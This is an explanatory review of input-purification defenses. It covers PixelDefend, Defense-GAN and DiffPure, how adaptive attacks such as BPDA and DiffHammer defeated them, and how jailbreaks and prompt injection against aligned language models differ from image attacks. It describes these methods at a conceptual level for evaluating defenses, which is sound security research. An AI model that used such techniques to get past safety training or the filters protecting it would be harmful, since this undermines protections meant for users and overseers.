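# Is pushing inputs back toward the data distribution a sound defense for aligned models?

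## What the defense does and what it assumes

Input purification is a way to protect a machine-learning model without changing the model itself. A program alters each incoming image or prompt to look more like the model's training data, then passes the altered version to the model. Researchers first built such defenses for image classifiers, because tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier give a wrong answer. Developers and researchers now try the same idea on aligned language models, which are meant to be helpful and refuse harmful requests, but which some users try to persuade or trick into complying. Whether the idea carries over depends on what "looks like the training data" means and whether attacks actually look different from that data.

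### Distributions and likelihoods

The data distribution is the pattern that makes some inputs common and others rare in a model's training data. Nobody can write this pattern down for photographs or for English, so developers fit a generative model to a large set of samples. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) describes the aim as a model whose new examples appear to come from the same, generally unknown, distribution as the samples. Many generative models can also take an input and return a number for how probable it is, called its likelihood (for images, strictly, a probability density).

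For text the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens before it. The likelihood of a whole passage is the product of these:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

If a passage has three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, its likelihood is their product, 0.01. Multiplying many probabilities gives long passages tiny likelihoods, so text defenses usually use perplexity, a per-token measure that is low for predictable text. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) builds its purifier around an image model that also computes likelihood by multiplying probabilities, pixel by pixel.

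Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, distinguishes the true distribution, the samples and the fitted model. The samples alone can't show how likely a new input is, since any sentence missing from the corpus would have probability zero. The fitted model assigns probability to unseen sentences by treating similar contexts alike. A defense has only this estimate to go on, so errors in the estimate become errors in the defense. Aboulalaâ also warns that high probability means "typical, not correct", because nothing in the training objective refers to the world. The objective doesn't refer to harm either, so a polite, grammatical request for something terrible can have high probability.

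Pushing an input toward higher likelihood does not necessarily make it more ordinary, because the likeliest inputs need not be normal ones. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) explains this with a bell curve in many dimensions. The density is highest at the center, but in $d$ dimensions nearly all samples fall at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from it, because there is far more volume at that distance. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so under such a curve a typical sample would be about 55 units from the center, and samples near the center would almost never occur. A biased coin behaves the same way. If it lands heads six times in ten, the single likeliest run of a thousand tosses is all heads, but a typical run has about 600 heads.

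### Attacks on classifiers and attacks on aligned models

An attack on an image classifier normally starts from an ordinary picture. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition. For a natural input $x$ and a distance measure $D$, an altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example if $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$ and the classifier gets $x'$ wrong. A common choice of distance is the largest change to any one pixel value. The definition assumes that small changes don't affect the true class, so a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a cat. This makes purification much easier, because the correction can aim for a nearby clean original with the same true class.

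A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an aligned model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* that developers add this safety training because a large training corpus inevitably contains harmful information. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that attacks on image classifiers and on aligned models differ in the property being protected. For a classifier, that property depends on the input, so replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack, because the answer should change. An aligned model should never produce harmful output, whatever the prompt, so the attacker can write anything, with no original input to stay close to and no natural limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the change.

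Some jailbreaks consist of a bluntly worded harmful request followed by a string of gibberish that a search program found. Deleting the gibberish leaves the harmful request intact, but in a form that the safety training covers, so the aligned model refuses it. A semantic jailbreak is written in fluent language and works through role-play or persuasive framing, so it has no gibberish to delete. The harmful request may be the whole meaning of the input, and the nearest "clean" text may be the same request in slightly different words.

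In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) arrange attacks on a scale by how constrained the attacker is. At the strict end, the attacker is given an input and can only make changes that a human can't detect. Next, the attacker can change the input visibly as long as its content survives. The looser settings allow any input that looks unsuspicious, then any input with the required content, and finally any input at all. The textbook image attack belongs at the strict end. Jailbreaks belong at or near the unconstrained end, because the prompt only has to convey the forbidden request.

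Prompt injection falls in between. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user acts against the model's designer. In a prompt injection, a third party acts against the user, for example by planting instructions in an email that the model will read. The email without the planted text is legitimate, so a purifier again has a target.

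The two settings also differ in how failures are counted. A classifier's answer is right or wrong, and robust accuracy is the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under attack. The measure for jailbreaks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce forbidden behavior, which requires first deciding what counts as forbidden. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that a language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so a fair test has to compare distributions of responses.

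### Filtering, purification and smoothing

A defender who can estimate how normal an input is could filter inputs by computing each one's likelihood or perplexity and rejecting those on the wrong side of a threshold. Filtering doesn't change inputs, so it can't garble them. But it can reject honest inputs that are unusual, such as a table of part numbers or text in a language that the generative model knows poorly. It also leaves a legitimate request unanswered if an attacker has tampered with it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, also report a theoretical obstacle, which is that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly.

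Purification accepts the input and moves it toward the data distribution. For images, the program may search for a more likely image within a small distance of the one it received. It may also use a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn noise into data step by step. One type of diffusion model is built around the gradient of the log of the data density, which, according to Lai and colleagues, indicates how to nudge a sample toward more likely regions. For text, a second language model usually paraphrases the prompt, in the expectation that this will remove gibberish but preserve a sensible question. In each case, the protected model receives an altered input instead of the one the user sent, which is the source of both the method's appeal and its risks.

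Smoothing makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes a vote. The noise is meant to scramble the precise details an attack depends on while leaving the ordinary content of a picture or sentence recognizable in most copies. Smoothing doesn't need to compute a likelihood, and it is less closely tied to the data distribution than the other two methods because it relies on the model handling noisy inputs correctly, even though such inputs are themselves unusual. Designers can address this by denoising each copy before the vote, which adds a purifier to smoothing. If the vote is lopsided enough, it can support a certificate, a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the decision. Filtering and purification don't provide such a proof by default.

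Vassilev et al. and Yi et al. both list detecting bad prompts separately from altering them. The distinction matters because evidence that attacks are easy to detect does not show that anyone can repair the prompts.

### Three assumptions

Purification protects a model only if all of the following hold.

1. Attacks lie in low-probability regions of the data distribution.
2. The correction removes the attack and keeps the legitimate meaning.
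3. An attacker cannot steer the correction itself.

*PixelDefend* is based on the claim that attacks are improbable inputs. This is plausible for pixel noise or random-looking suffixes, but it is not true by definition. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues notes that adversarial examples may come from outside the training distribution or from within it. Aligned models also have more than one training distribution, because they get their abilities from broad training on text and then go through much narrower safety training. According to the taxonomy, some jailbreaks fall inside the first distribution but outside the second. The model understands the prompt but saw too few like it while learning to refuse, as can happen when a request is translated into a less common language. A likelihood computed from general text measures distance from the broad distribution, so it may miss prompts that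 are unusual only relative to the safety training data.

Whether the defense can remove the attack and keep the legitimate meaning depends on how far it moves the input. For images, Song and colleagues note that a large allowed change may alter what the picture shows, while a small one may fail to bring it back to the distribution. They observe that, at the extreme, purification turns every image into the single most probable one, which is like the all-heads run in the coin-toss example. Text has no obvious measure for the allowed change, since a paraphrase can keep the sense while replacing every word, or lose it by changing one. For a semantic jailbreak, keeping the meaning conflicts with removing the attack, because a faithful paraphrase of a persuasive harmful request is still persuasive and harmful.

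An attacker can steer a purifier because it is only another function. Let $g$ be the purifier and $f$ the model behind it. The attacker needs an input $x'$ for which $f(g(x'))$ is wrong, whether or not $x'$ would fool $f$ directly, and nothing guarantees that such inputs are rare. When $g$ is itself a language model that takes the attacker's text as input, it may be open to the same kinds of manipulation as the model it protects.

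The other two assumptions also depend on this third one. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which a defender can learn to recognize. Once the procedure depends on the defense, there is no fixed distribution to recognize. An attacker who knows about a likelihood test can search for attacks that also have high likelihood. Past attackers had no reason to do this, so a finding that their attacks were improbable may not hold for attackers who know about the test.

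### What the attacker knows

Security researchers state in advance what they allow the attacker to know. In a white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model, including its architecture, parameters, internal states and gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the output. In a black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide this case by whether the attacker sees the model's scores for possible outputs or only the final text or label. Gray-box settings fall in between and include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

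An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defense it faces. This is separate from having white-box access, although Vassilev and colleagues treat it as part of the white-box idea. An attacker who can only type prompts may still know that a paraphraser rewrites them before they reach the model, and choose wording that the paraphraser will preserve. Conversely, an attack with full access to the classifier's parameters is not adaptive if it ignores the purifier.

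The argument for judging a defense against an attacker who knows how it works goes back to Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a small secret is public. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it through queries. Random noise drawn afresh for each input meets this standard, as long as the attacker knows how the defender draws it. The existence of a purifier is a poor secret by the same standard, because replacing it means building another purifier.

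The other reason is that robustness is a claim about the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs: a million random tests have a chance of just under 0.1% of revealing the fault, yet an adversary goes looking for it. For a purified classifier, robust accuracy in the strict sense is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(g(x')) = y\}\Big],$$

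the share of natural inputs $x$, with true label $y$, for which every permitted change still leads to the right answer. The minimum runs over inputs to the whole system, purifier included. A test that computes its attacks against $f$ alone and then feeds them through $g$ measures something else, and the number it yields can only be equal or higher.

Even an attack aimed at the whole system can miss harmful inputs that still exist, because some defenses garble the gradients that the attack program follows. Purifiers are prone to this, since they insert a long and sometimes random computation ahead of the model. Slowing an attack down doesn't make a defense robust either. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) counts two defenses as equally robust if attacking one takes a second and attacking the other takes ten, and Nasr and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a defense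 that a cluster of processors can break in a day.

No standard program can replace an attacker who knows the defense. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that adaptive attacks are hard to automate and need careful tuning to each defense. Reported robustness therefore depends partly on how hard the evaluators tried to break the defense. Automation is even harder for language models because text consists of discrete tokens, which a program can't optimize directly by gradient descent. Inventive people still find jailbreaks that automated attacks miss.

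## PixelDefend: the first purifier and how it was broken

An image altered to fool one classifier often fools others too. This suggested to Song and colleagues that attacked images share some property, which they proposed was low probability under the training distribution. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs has no training examples in the sparse regions where attacked images fall, so it makes mistakes there, much as a network trained on scanned handwriting makes mistakes on photographs of house numbers. The researchers checked this by measuring the likelihood of attacked images, then built PixelDefend to move such images back toward the region covered by the training data.

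### The likelihood of attacked images

Their generative model was a PixelCNN, a neural network that goes through an image row by row and predicts each color value from the values before it. They trained it on clean images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes. The usual score for such a model is the number of bits per dimension,

$$\mathrm{BPD}(X) = -\frac{\log_2 p(X)}{3072},$$

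where 3,072 is the number of color values in a CIFAR-10 image. Lower scores mean likelier images, and clean test images average about 3.0. Small differences in this score are enormous differences in probability: an image that scores one bit worse is $2^{3072}$ times less likely.

To judge a new image $X'$, Song and colleagues rank its likelihood among those of the $N$ training images and turn the rank into a p-value:

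$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : p(X_i) \le p(X')\}}{N+1}.$$

If only 500 of 50,000 training images are as unlikely as the new one, the p-value is about 0.01. Images from the training distribution should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Clean test images came close to this, which shows that the PixelCNN had not just memorized its training set and would not give every new photograph a low p-value.

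The attacked images had different p-values from clean images. Song and colleagues let each attack change any color value by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, which people barely notice. The test worked best on attacks that make larger changes: random noise, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many smaller steps. Images attacked with DeepFool or the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which look for the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer, had p-values closer to those of clean images, but still clearly different.

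The result for random noise fits poorly with this explanation. Of 10,000 clean test images, 175 scored above 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 9,874 after random noise was added. Yet the classifier still got 87.3% of the noisy images right, against 92% of the clean ones. Song and colleagues reply that this tolerance comes from the network's design, not the data. They describe an artificial classifier that answers normally below 4.5 bits and guesses above it, which would score about 90.6% on clean images and 11% on noisy ones. This example shows that training data don't determine how a classifier behaves in improbable regions, but not that improbability causes the mistakes. A filter set at 4.5 bits would also reject almost every noisy image, even though the classifier gets the great majority of them right.

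### The pixel-by-pixel search

PixelDefend looks for the likeliest image $X^*$ in a small box around the input $X$:

$$\max_{X^*}\; p(X^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|X^* - X\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{defend}}.$$

PixelDefend can change each color value by at most $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$, which Song and colleagues set to 16 for CIFAR-10. The attacks they were most concerned with changed values by at most 8, so the clean original is within this limit. But the search only looks for a more likely image, and nothing directs it to the original.

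An exact search is computationally out of reach, and a standard gradient-based optimizer made most images less likely instead of more. Song and colleagues therefore settled for a greedy procedure:

1. Start with the first color value at the top left and list every value within 16 of it, so that a value of 100 may become anything from 84 to 116.
2. Run the PixelCNN to get a probability for each candidate, given the values already chosen.
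3. Keep the likeliest candidate, write it into the image and go on to the next color value.

The procedure never revisits a choice, so it can miss better images. Purified images were still somewhat less likely than clean ones on average, but the statistical test could barely distinguish purified DeepFool and CW images from clean ones. Caching some repeated calculations let one graphics card purify 3.6 images per second.

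Song and colleagues then passed the purified images to an unmodified ResNet, a common type of image classifier. Its accuracy at the attack limit of 8 was as follows.

| Attack | No defense | With PixelDefend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% |
| Random noise | 87% | 83% |
| FGSM | 15% | 46% |
| BIM | 0% | 46% |
| DeepFool | 6% | 80% |
| CW | 0% | 78% |

The purifier lowered accuracy by seven points on clean images but raised it by far more under attack. Song and colleagues got their best result against the strongest attack, 70% accuracy, by combining the purifier with adversarial training, which trains the classifier to label attacked images correctly. This version also left an image unchanged if it was already likely enough. They chose the cutoff using knowledge of the attacks, and they acknowledge that this version is no longer independent of the attack method.

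All these attacks had access to the classifier's parameters but did not account for the purifier. Song and colleagues considered an attacker who targets both at once, and gave three reasons to expect such attacks to fail. First, they had tried one, writing out the purification as a single very deep network and running BIM against it. After about ten hours on 100 images, it returned them unchanged. Second, gradient methods had trouble with the purifier's own search problem. Third, they had trained the PixelCNN and the classifier separately, so a change that makes an image more likely under the PixelCNN should seldom also make the classifier err. They released their code and invited others to attack it.

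### Obfuscated gradients and the identity trick

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, took up the invitation. A white-box attack normally computes the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the input, takes a small step in that direction, trims the result to the permitted limit and repeats. With a purifier $g$ in front of the classifier $f$, the chain rule gives

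$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla f(g(x)),$$

where $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of the purifier's output with respect to its input. PixelDefend runs a neural network thousands of times in sequence, with each run depending on earlier ones. Multiplying derivatives along such a chain can shrink them to almost nothing, and then the attack program has no direction to follow. The classifier may be as easy to fool as ever.

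A defense masks gradients when it keeps an attacker from getting useful ones. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) traces gradient masking through several generations of broken defenses. Athalye and colleagues call gradients obfuscated when the masking results from the defense's design. Some designs shatter gradients with operations such as rounding, which have no useful derivative. Randomized designs give a different gradient on each run, and long computations like PixelDefend's make gradients vanish or explode. Of nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate, seven relied on one of these effects. Athalye and colleagues' new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

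The attack on PixelDefend exploits the fact that a purifier is supposed to change an image only slightly. If $g(x) \approx x$, then $J_g$ is roughly the identity matrix, and the attacker can leave it out:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker purifies the current image as the defender would, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and uses it to update the unpurified image. Athalye and colleagues call the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. It replaces a component that is hard to differentiate with a smooth approximation, but only when computing gradients. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but they point in a useful direction often enough for it to succeed. The attack must still run the real purifier on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues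 treated PixelDefend as the identity in both directions, the attack failed completely because it targeted only the classifier.

On CIFAR-10, BPDA cut the accuracy of a purified classifier to 9%, slightly worse than guessing among ten classes. Each pixel could change by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. This equals 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, the limit at which Song and colleagues had reported 46% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues also put PixelDefend in front of a classifier trained with a stronger form of adversarial training. That classifier got 47% right on its own, and adding PixelDefend did not improve its accuracy.

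Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached much the same result without computing gradients. Their attack nudges the image in a random direction and in the opposite one, compares the two outputs, and estimates from many such pairs which way to move. It uses only the outputs of the purifier and classifier combined, so vanishing gradients don't hinder it. Their version of PixelDefend was 75% accurate against an attack aimed at the classifier alone and about 10% accurate against this one. The attack takes a lot of computation, and Uesato and colleagues caution that a longer search might find more failures.

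They also undercut the argument that relied on the difficulty of the purifier's search problem. They found that gradient descent works well on this problem once the PixelCNN represents each color value with a smooth curve instead of 256 separate options, so the difficulty Song and colleagues had came from how they set up the model.

Uesato and colleagues also tested a denoising network that had won a competition against more than 100 attacks, whose designers did not know which defense they faced. An ordinary program can compute the network's gradients, so nothing is obfuscated. Accuracy was 75% against attacks aimed at the bare classifier but 0% against a standard gradient attack on the whole system, so denoising gave no measurable protection once the attacker could take it into account. This makes it less plausible that purification helps a little and that the attacks described above merely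 overpower it.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that BPDA's identity trick works well on blurring and image compression, which barely change a picture, but much less well on purifiers built from diffusion models, which change even clean images considerably. If BPDA fails against such a purifier, that is weak evidence of robustness, since *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes generative purifiers in general as particularly susceptible once an attacker computes the gradients accurately.

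### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, had a more drastic idea, which was to discard the user's pixels altogether. Their purifier uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN. One part of it, the generator $G$, learns to turn a short list of numbers $z$, called a code, into a realistic image, while a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Given an input $x$, the defense searches for the code whose image comes closest,

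$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2,$$

and hands $G(z^*)$ to the classifier. The search takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points. If the generator can draw only clean-looking images, there should be no room for adversarial noise in the result.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the CW attack left one undefended classifier with 14.1% accuracy, and Defense-GAN raised this to 98.9%. Samangouei and colleagues credited part of this improvement to the search loop, because an attacker would have to carry gradients back through all its steps. Athalye and colleagues saw the same loop as a warning sign. The CW attack had no limit on how much it could change a digit, and could even turn a 3 into an 8. It still fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time, so something must have been wrong with the attack's search.

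They first searched the generator's own images for ones that closely resembled a given digit but fooled the classifier. They found one every time, and the average change was only 1.46 times as large as that needed to fool an undefended classifier. These adversarial examples lie on the manifold the generator has learned, so a perfect projection would leave them unchanged and the classifier would misclassify them.

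Defense-GAN's projection is imperfect because its search usually ends at a slightly different code, and that error was enough to spoil the attack. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which lowered accuracy to 55%. Of the seven broken defenses, only Defense-GAN partly held up, and it did so because its search was inaccurate. Athalye and colleagues ran these tests on MNIST, which they call a much easier task than CIFAR-10, because Defense-GAN's designers had not claimed security on CIFAR-10.

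In *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017, revised 2019), Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues broke the defense almost completely. They too searched among the generator's images, but they added random noise around each candidate and looked for ones that fooled the classifier on average, so the attack still works if the projection lands slightly off target. Under the same limit on the size of the change, accuracy fell to 3% with the settings Athalye and colleagues had used and to 5% with the original settings.

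### Whether attacks leave a statistical trace

Athalye and colleagues refuted PixelDefend's claim to robustness, but they did not test the observation that had inspired the defense. They measured whether the classifier erred, not how likely the successful adversarial images were. PixelDefend could have failed even if every one of those images had been highly improbable.

Uesato and colleagues did test it, using a PixelCNN as a filter. With a threshold of 4.68 bits per dimension, which rejects 1% of clean images, they caught 99.7% of attacked images when the attacker ignored the filter. They then let the attacker minimize

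$$J(x) + \lambda\, \ell(x),$$

where $J$ is low when the classifier errs, $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood under the PixelCNN, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. At the same threshold, the filter caught none of the new images. They fooled the classifier and were likelier than the photographs they came from. This also disposes of the hope that separately trained models would make the two goals hard to combine.

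Song and colleagues noticed that a PixelCNN detects changes that lower an image's likelihood much more easily than changes that raise it. Their p-value test has the same weakness, because an image with unusually high likelihood gets a p-value near 1 and passes.

The trace also depends on the model used to measure it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined an earlier detector that estimates density from a classifier's last hidden layer instead of from pixels. On CIFAR-10, attacked images scored as more likely than the originals 80% of the time, although the attacker had not tried to evade the detector. A PixelCNN is sensitive to the fine disturbances between neighboring pixels that these attacks create. That sensitivity would also explain why it reacts so strongly to harmless noise.

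Later detectors have run into the same problem. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies images altered so that people would no longer recognize what they show, but a classifier still gives the same answer. A detector based on distance from normal data in the classifier's internal features caught all of these images at a 5% false-alarm rate. It caught none once the attacker also minimized that distance. A likelihood filter can still be useful against attackers who reuse published attacks unchanged.

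## DiffPure: purification with diffusion models

After PixelDefend and Defense-GAN failed, it was still unclear whether purification was a bad idea or the generative models of 2017 and 2018 were too weak for it. Researchers had a reason to try again once diffusion models produced more convincing and more varied images than GANs. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, in the hope of removing the attack too. They also attacked DiffPure with gradients computed through the purifier, which made their results more credible than PixelDefend's.

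### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure treats each image in three steps.

1. Add Gaussian noise up to a chosen time $t^*$, on a scale where 0 is the original image and 1 is pure noise.
2. Run the diffusion model's learned reverse process from $t^*$ back to 0.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining.

The first step takes a single calculation:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\varepsilon.$$

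Here $x_a$ is the attacked image, $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, and $\alpha(t)$ falls from 1 toward 0 as $t$ grows. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly set $t^*$ to 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, $\alpha$ is then about 0.9, so the image keeps about 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Color values run from −1 to 1, so an attacker who may change each value by 8 out of 255 can move it by about 0.06. The noise's standard deviation is roughly five times that limit.

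The reverse process takes many small steps backward in time, each of the form

$$d\hat{x} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,[\hat{x} + 2 s_\theta(\hat{x},t)]\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w}.$$

The function $\beta(t)$ sets the noise rate. The neural network $s_\theta$ estimates the gradient of the log density of noisy images. The last term adds a little fresh noise at every step, so purifying the same image twice gives different results.

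Nie and colleagues justify adding noise with a theorem. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noising up to time $t$, and $q_t$ the corresponding distribution of attacked images. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, can only shrink as the noise grows:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) \le 0.$$

With enough noise, attacked and clean images give the diffusion model nearly the same distribution of inputs. But the theorem holds for any two starting distributions, so noise also makes pictures of cats and dogs more alike. Purification therefore needs a noise level that obscures the attack but leaves the animal recognizable. Nie and colleagues expect such a level to exist because an attack consists of small local details, while an image's class depends on larger shapes that survive more noise.

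A second theorem limits how far purification can move a single image. If the network's output has bounded size, then with high probability

$$\|\hat{x}(0) - x\| \le \|\varepsilon_a\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma(t^*)\,C_s,$$

where $x$ is the clean original, $\hat{x}(0)$ is the purified image, $\varepsilon_a$ is the attacker's change, $\gamma(t^*)$ grows with the amount of noise, and $C_\delta$ and $C_s$ are constants. The last two terms grow with $t^*$, which is a reason to keep the noise low. But the first term is the full size of the attack, and nothing in the bound reduces it. The theorem limits the damage that purification can do, without promising that the purified image is closer to the original than the attacked one was.

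As $t^*$ rose, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. On CIFAR-10, raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91% to 89% but raised accuracy against a BPDA attack from 77% to 81%.

### The first results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8 out of 255 per color value, the limit used in the PixelDefend tests. They put it in front of two ordinary classifiers, WideResNet-28-10 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, and ran AutoAttack, a set of four attacks commonly used to rank defenses. Robust accuracy was 70.64% with the smaller network and 71.29% with the larger one. Both figures were about five points higher than those of the best classifiers of the same types adversarially trained without extra data.

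DiffPure also worked against several kinds of attack without special preparation for each. A ResNet-50 classifier trained to resist small color changes classified 49% of images correctly under such changes, but only 4.8% when the attacker slightly warped the picture instead. An ordinary ResNet-50 with DiffPure in front of it classified 70% correctly under the color changes and 55% under the warping.

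To attack the whole system, Nie and colleagues needed a gradient through a long chain of denoising steps. Storing every step would take too much memory, so they used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and uses the same amount of memory however long the chain is. Because each purification draws new noise, they also averaged the gradient over 20 random runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). This took so much computation that they tested only 512 images.

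One of their side experiments suggested that much of the defense's robustness came from randomness. When they replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one based on the same diffusion model, clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.8%, but accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. Nie and colleagues suspected that the deterministic version was simply easier to attack. If so, an attacker who handled the randomness better might also lower the random version's accuracy.

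### Correcting the gradients

The adjoint method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy is limited by the numerical solver. A diffusion model can remove a given amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so an attacker can build a shorter version of the purifier, compute its gradient directly and use that gradient against the full version. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) combined this method with projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual step-by-step white-box attack. With WideResNet-28-10, DiffPure scored 74.38% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used gradients from the shorter version.

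Measured robustness also depended on the attack. AutoAttack suits defenses without randomness, and even with the better gradients it only brought DiffPure down to 63.60%. BPDA, the method that had broken PixelDefend, left it at 81.45%. Other purifiers had been evaluated with BPDA, including GDMP, a diffusion purifier that also steers the denoised image toward the input. GDMP's robust accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under Lee and Kim's attack.

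*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) computes the full gradient without holding the whole chain in memory. It saves the intermediate images, then works backward, rebuilding the calculation one step at a time. The attack also tries to make the images in the denoising sequence differ from the corresponding images in the noising sequence. This gives it useful gradients at intermediate steps, so it depends less on the gradient from the classifier. On CIFAR-10, at the same limit of 8/255, robust accuracy was more than 20 points lower than under earlier attacks.

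In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure using full gradients and a longer search of 200 steps, averaging over 20 random runs at each step. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 45.83%, compared with the 71.29% that Nie and colleagues had reported and 51.13% under Lee and Kim's method. Doubling the number of steps or runs changed the result by less than half a percentage point, so extending this type of attack further would probably not lower accuracy much more.

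Li and colleagues trace the weakness to the assumption behind DiffPure's first theorem. At noise levels low enough to preserve the picture, attacked images still differ noticeably from clean ones, but the diffusion model has only learned to remove noise from clean ones. For their own purifier, ADBM, they train the diffusion model to recover the originals from noisy attacked images. On CIFAR-10 it was 4.4 points more robust than DiffPure on average, a modest gain for a purifier that needs attacked images for training.

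These tests take a lot of computation, which helps explain why the early estimates were so high. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a similar attack on 1,024 larger photographs took about seven days on eight graphics cards.

### Attackers who know the random draws

Averaging helps an attacker find changes that work on many noise patterns, but an attacker who knows which noise the purifier will draw doesn't need to average. Liu and colleagues tested this case with two smaller purifiers built on DiffPure's design. One adds noise both before and during denoising, and the other only before. Both lost most of their robustness, but only when the attacker knew every random draw. The first stayed fairly robust when the attacker knew the draws for only one stage.

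Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, got a different result. When they made DiffPure's added noise the same every time, robust accuracy fell only from 88% to 67%. They concluded that most of the protection comes from denoising rather than randomness. But 88% is far higher than the careful evaluations by Lee and Kim or Li and colleagues suggest, so the attack may have been too weak to show how much the noise mattered.

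An attacker normally couldn't know freshly drawn noise without predicting the random-number generator's output, so these experiments are more useful for explaining why the defense works than for estimating how well it would work in practice.

### Submitting the same image again

A purifier that draws new noise each time also gives the attacker a new chance each time. Evaluators usually purified the finished attack image once and checked the classifier's answer. A score of 50% on such a test could mean that half the images always fool the system and the other half never do. It could also mean that every image fools it half the time, in which case an attacker who submits each image ten times will succeed with about 999 out of 1,000. In general, if one submission succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent tries is

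$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

Even a 10% chance per try becomes 65% after ten tries.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that testing each image once underestimates this risk. They counted an image as lost if any of several purifications, usually ten, failed. They also found that averaging gradients across noise draws can lead the attack in the wrong direction, because some draws are hard to exploit. Their attack, DiffHammer, concentrates on the vulnerable draws. Under the ten-try rule, it left DiffPure with 22.66% robust accuracy on WideResNet-70-16.

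Ten tries might be reasonable for a login system that locks people out after repeated failures. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu point out in *DiffBreak* (2024, presented at NeurIPS 2025) that a spammer can try as often as they like. Someone trying to get a forbidden answer from a chatbot can often resend a prompt too, and needs it to work only once.

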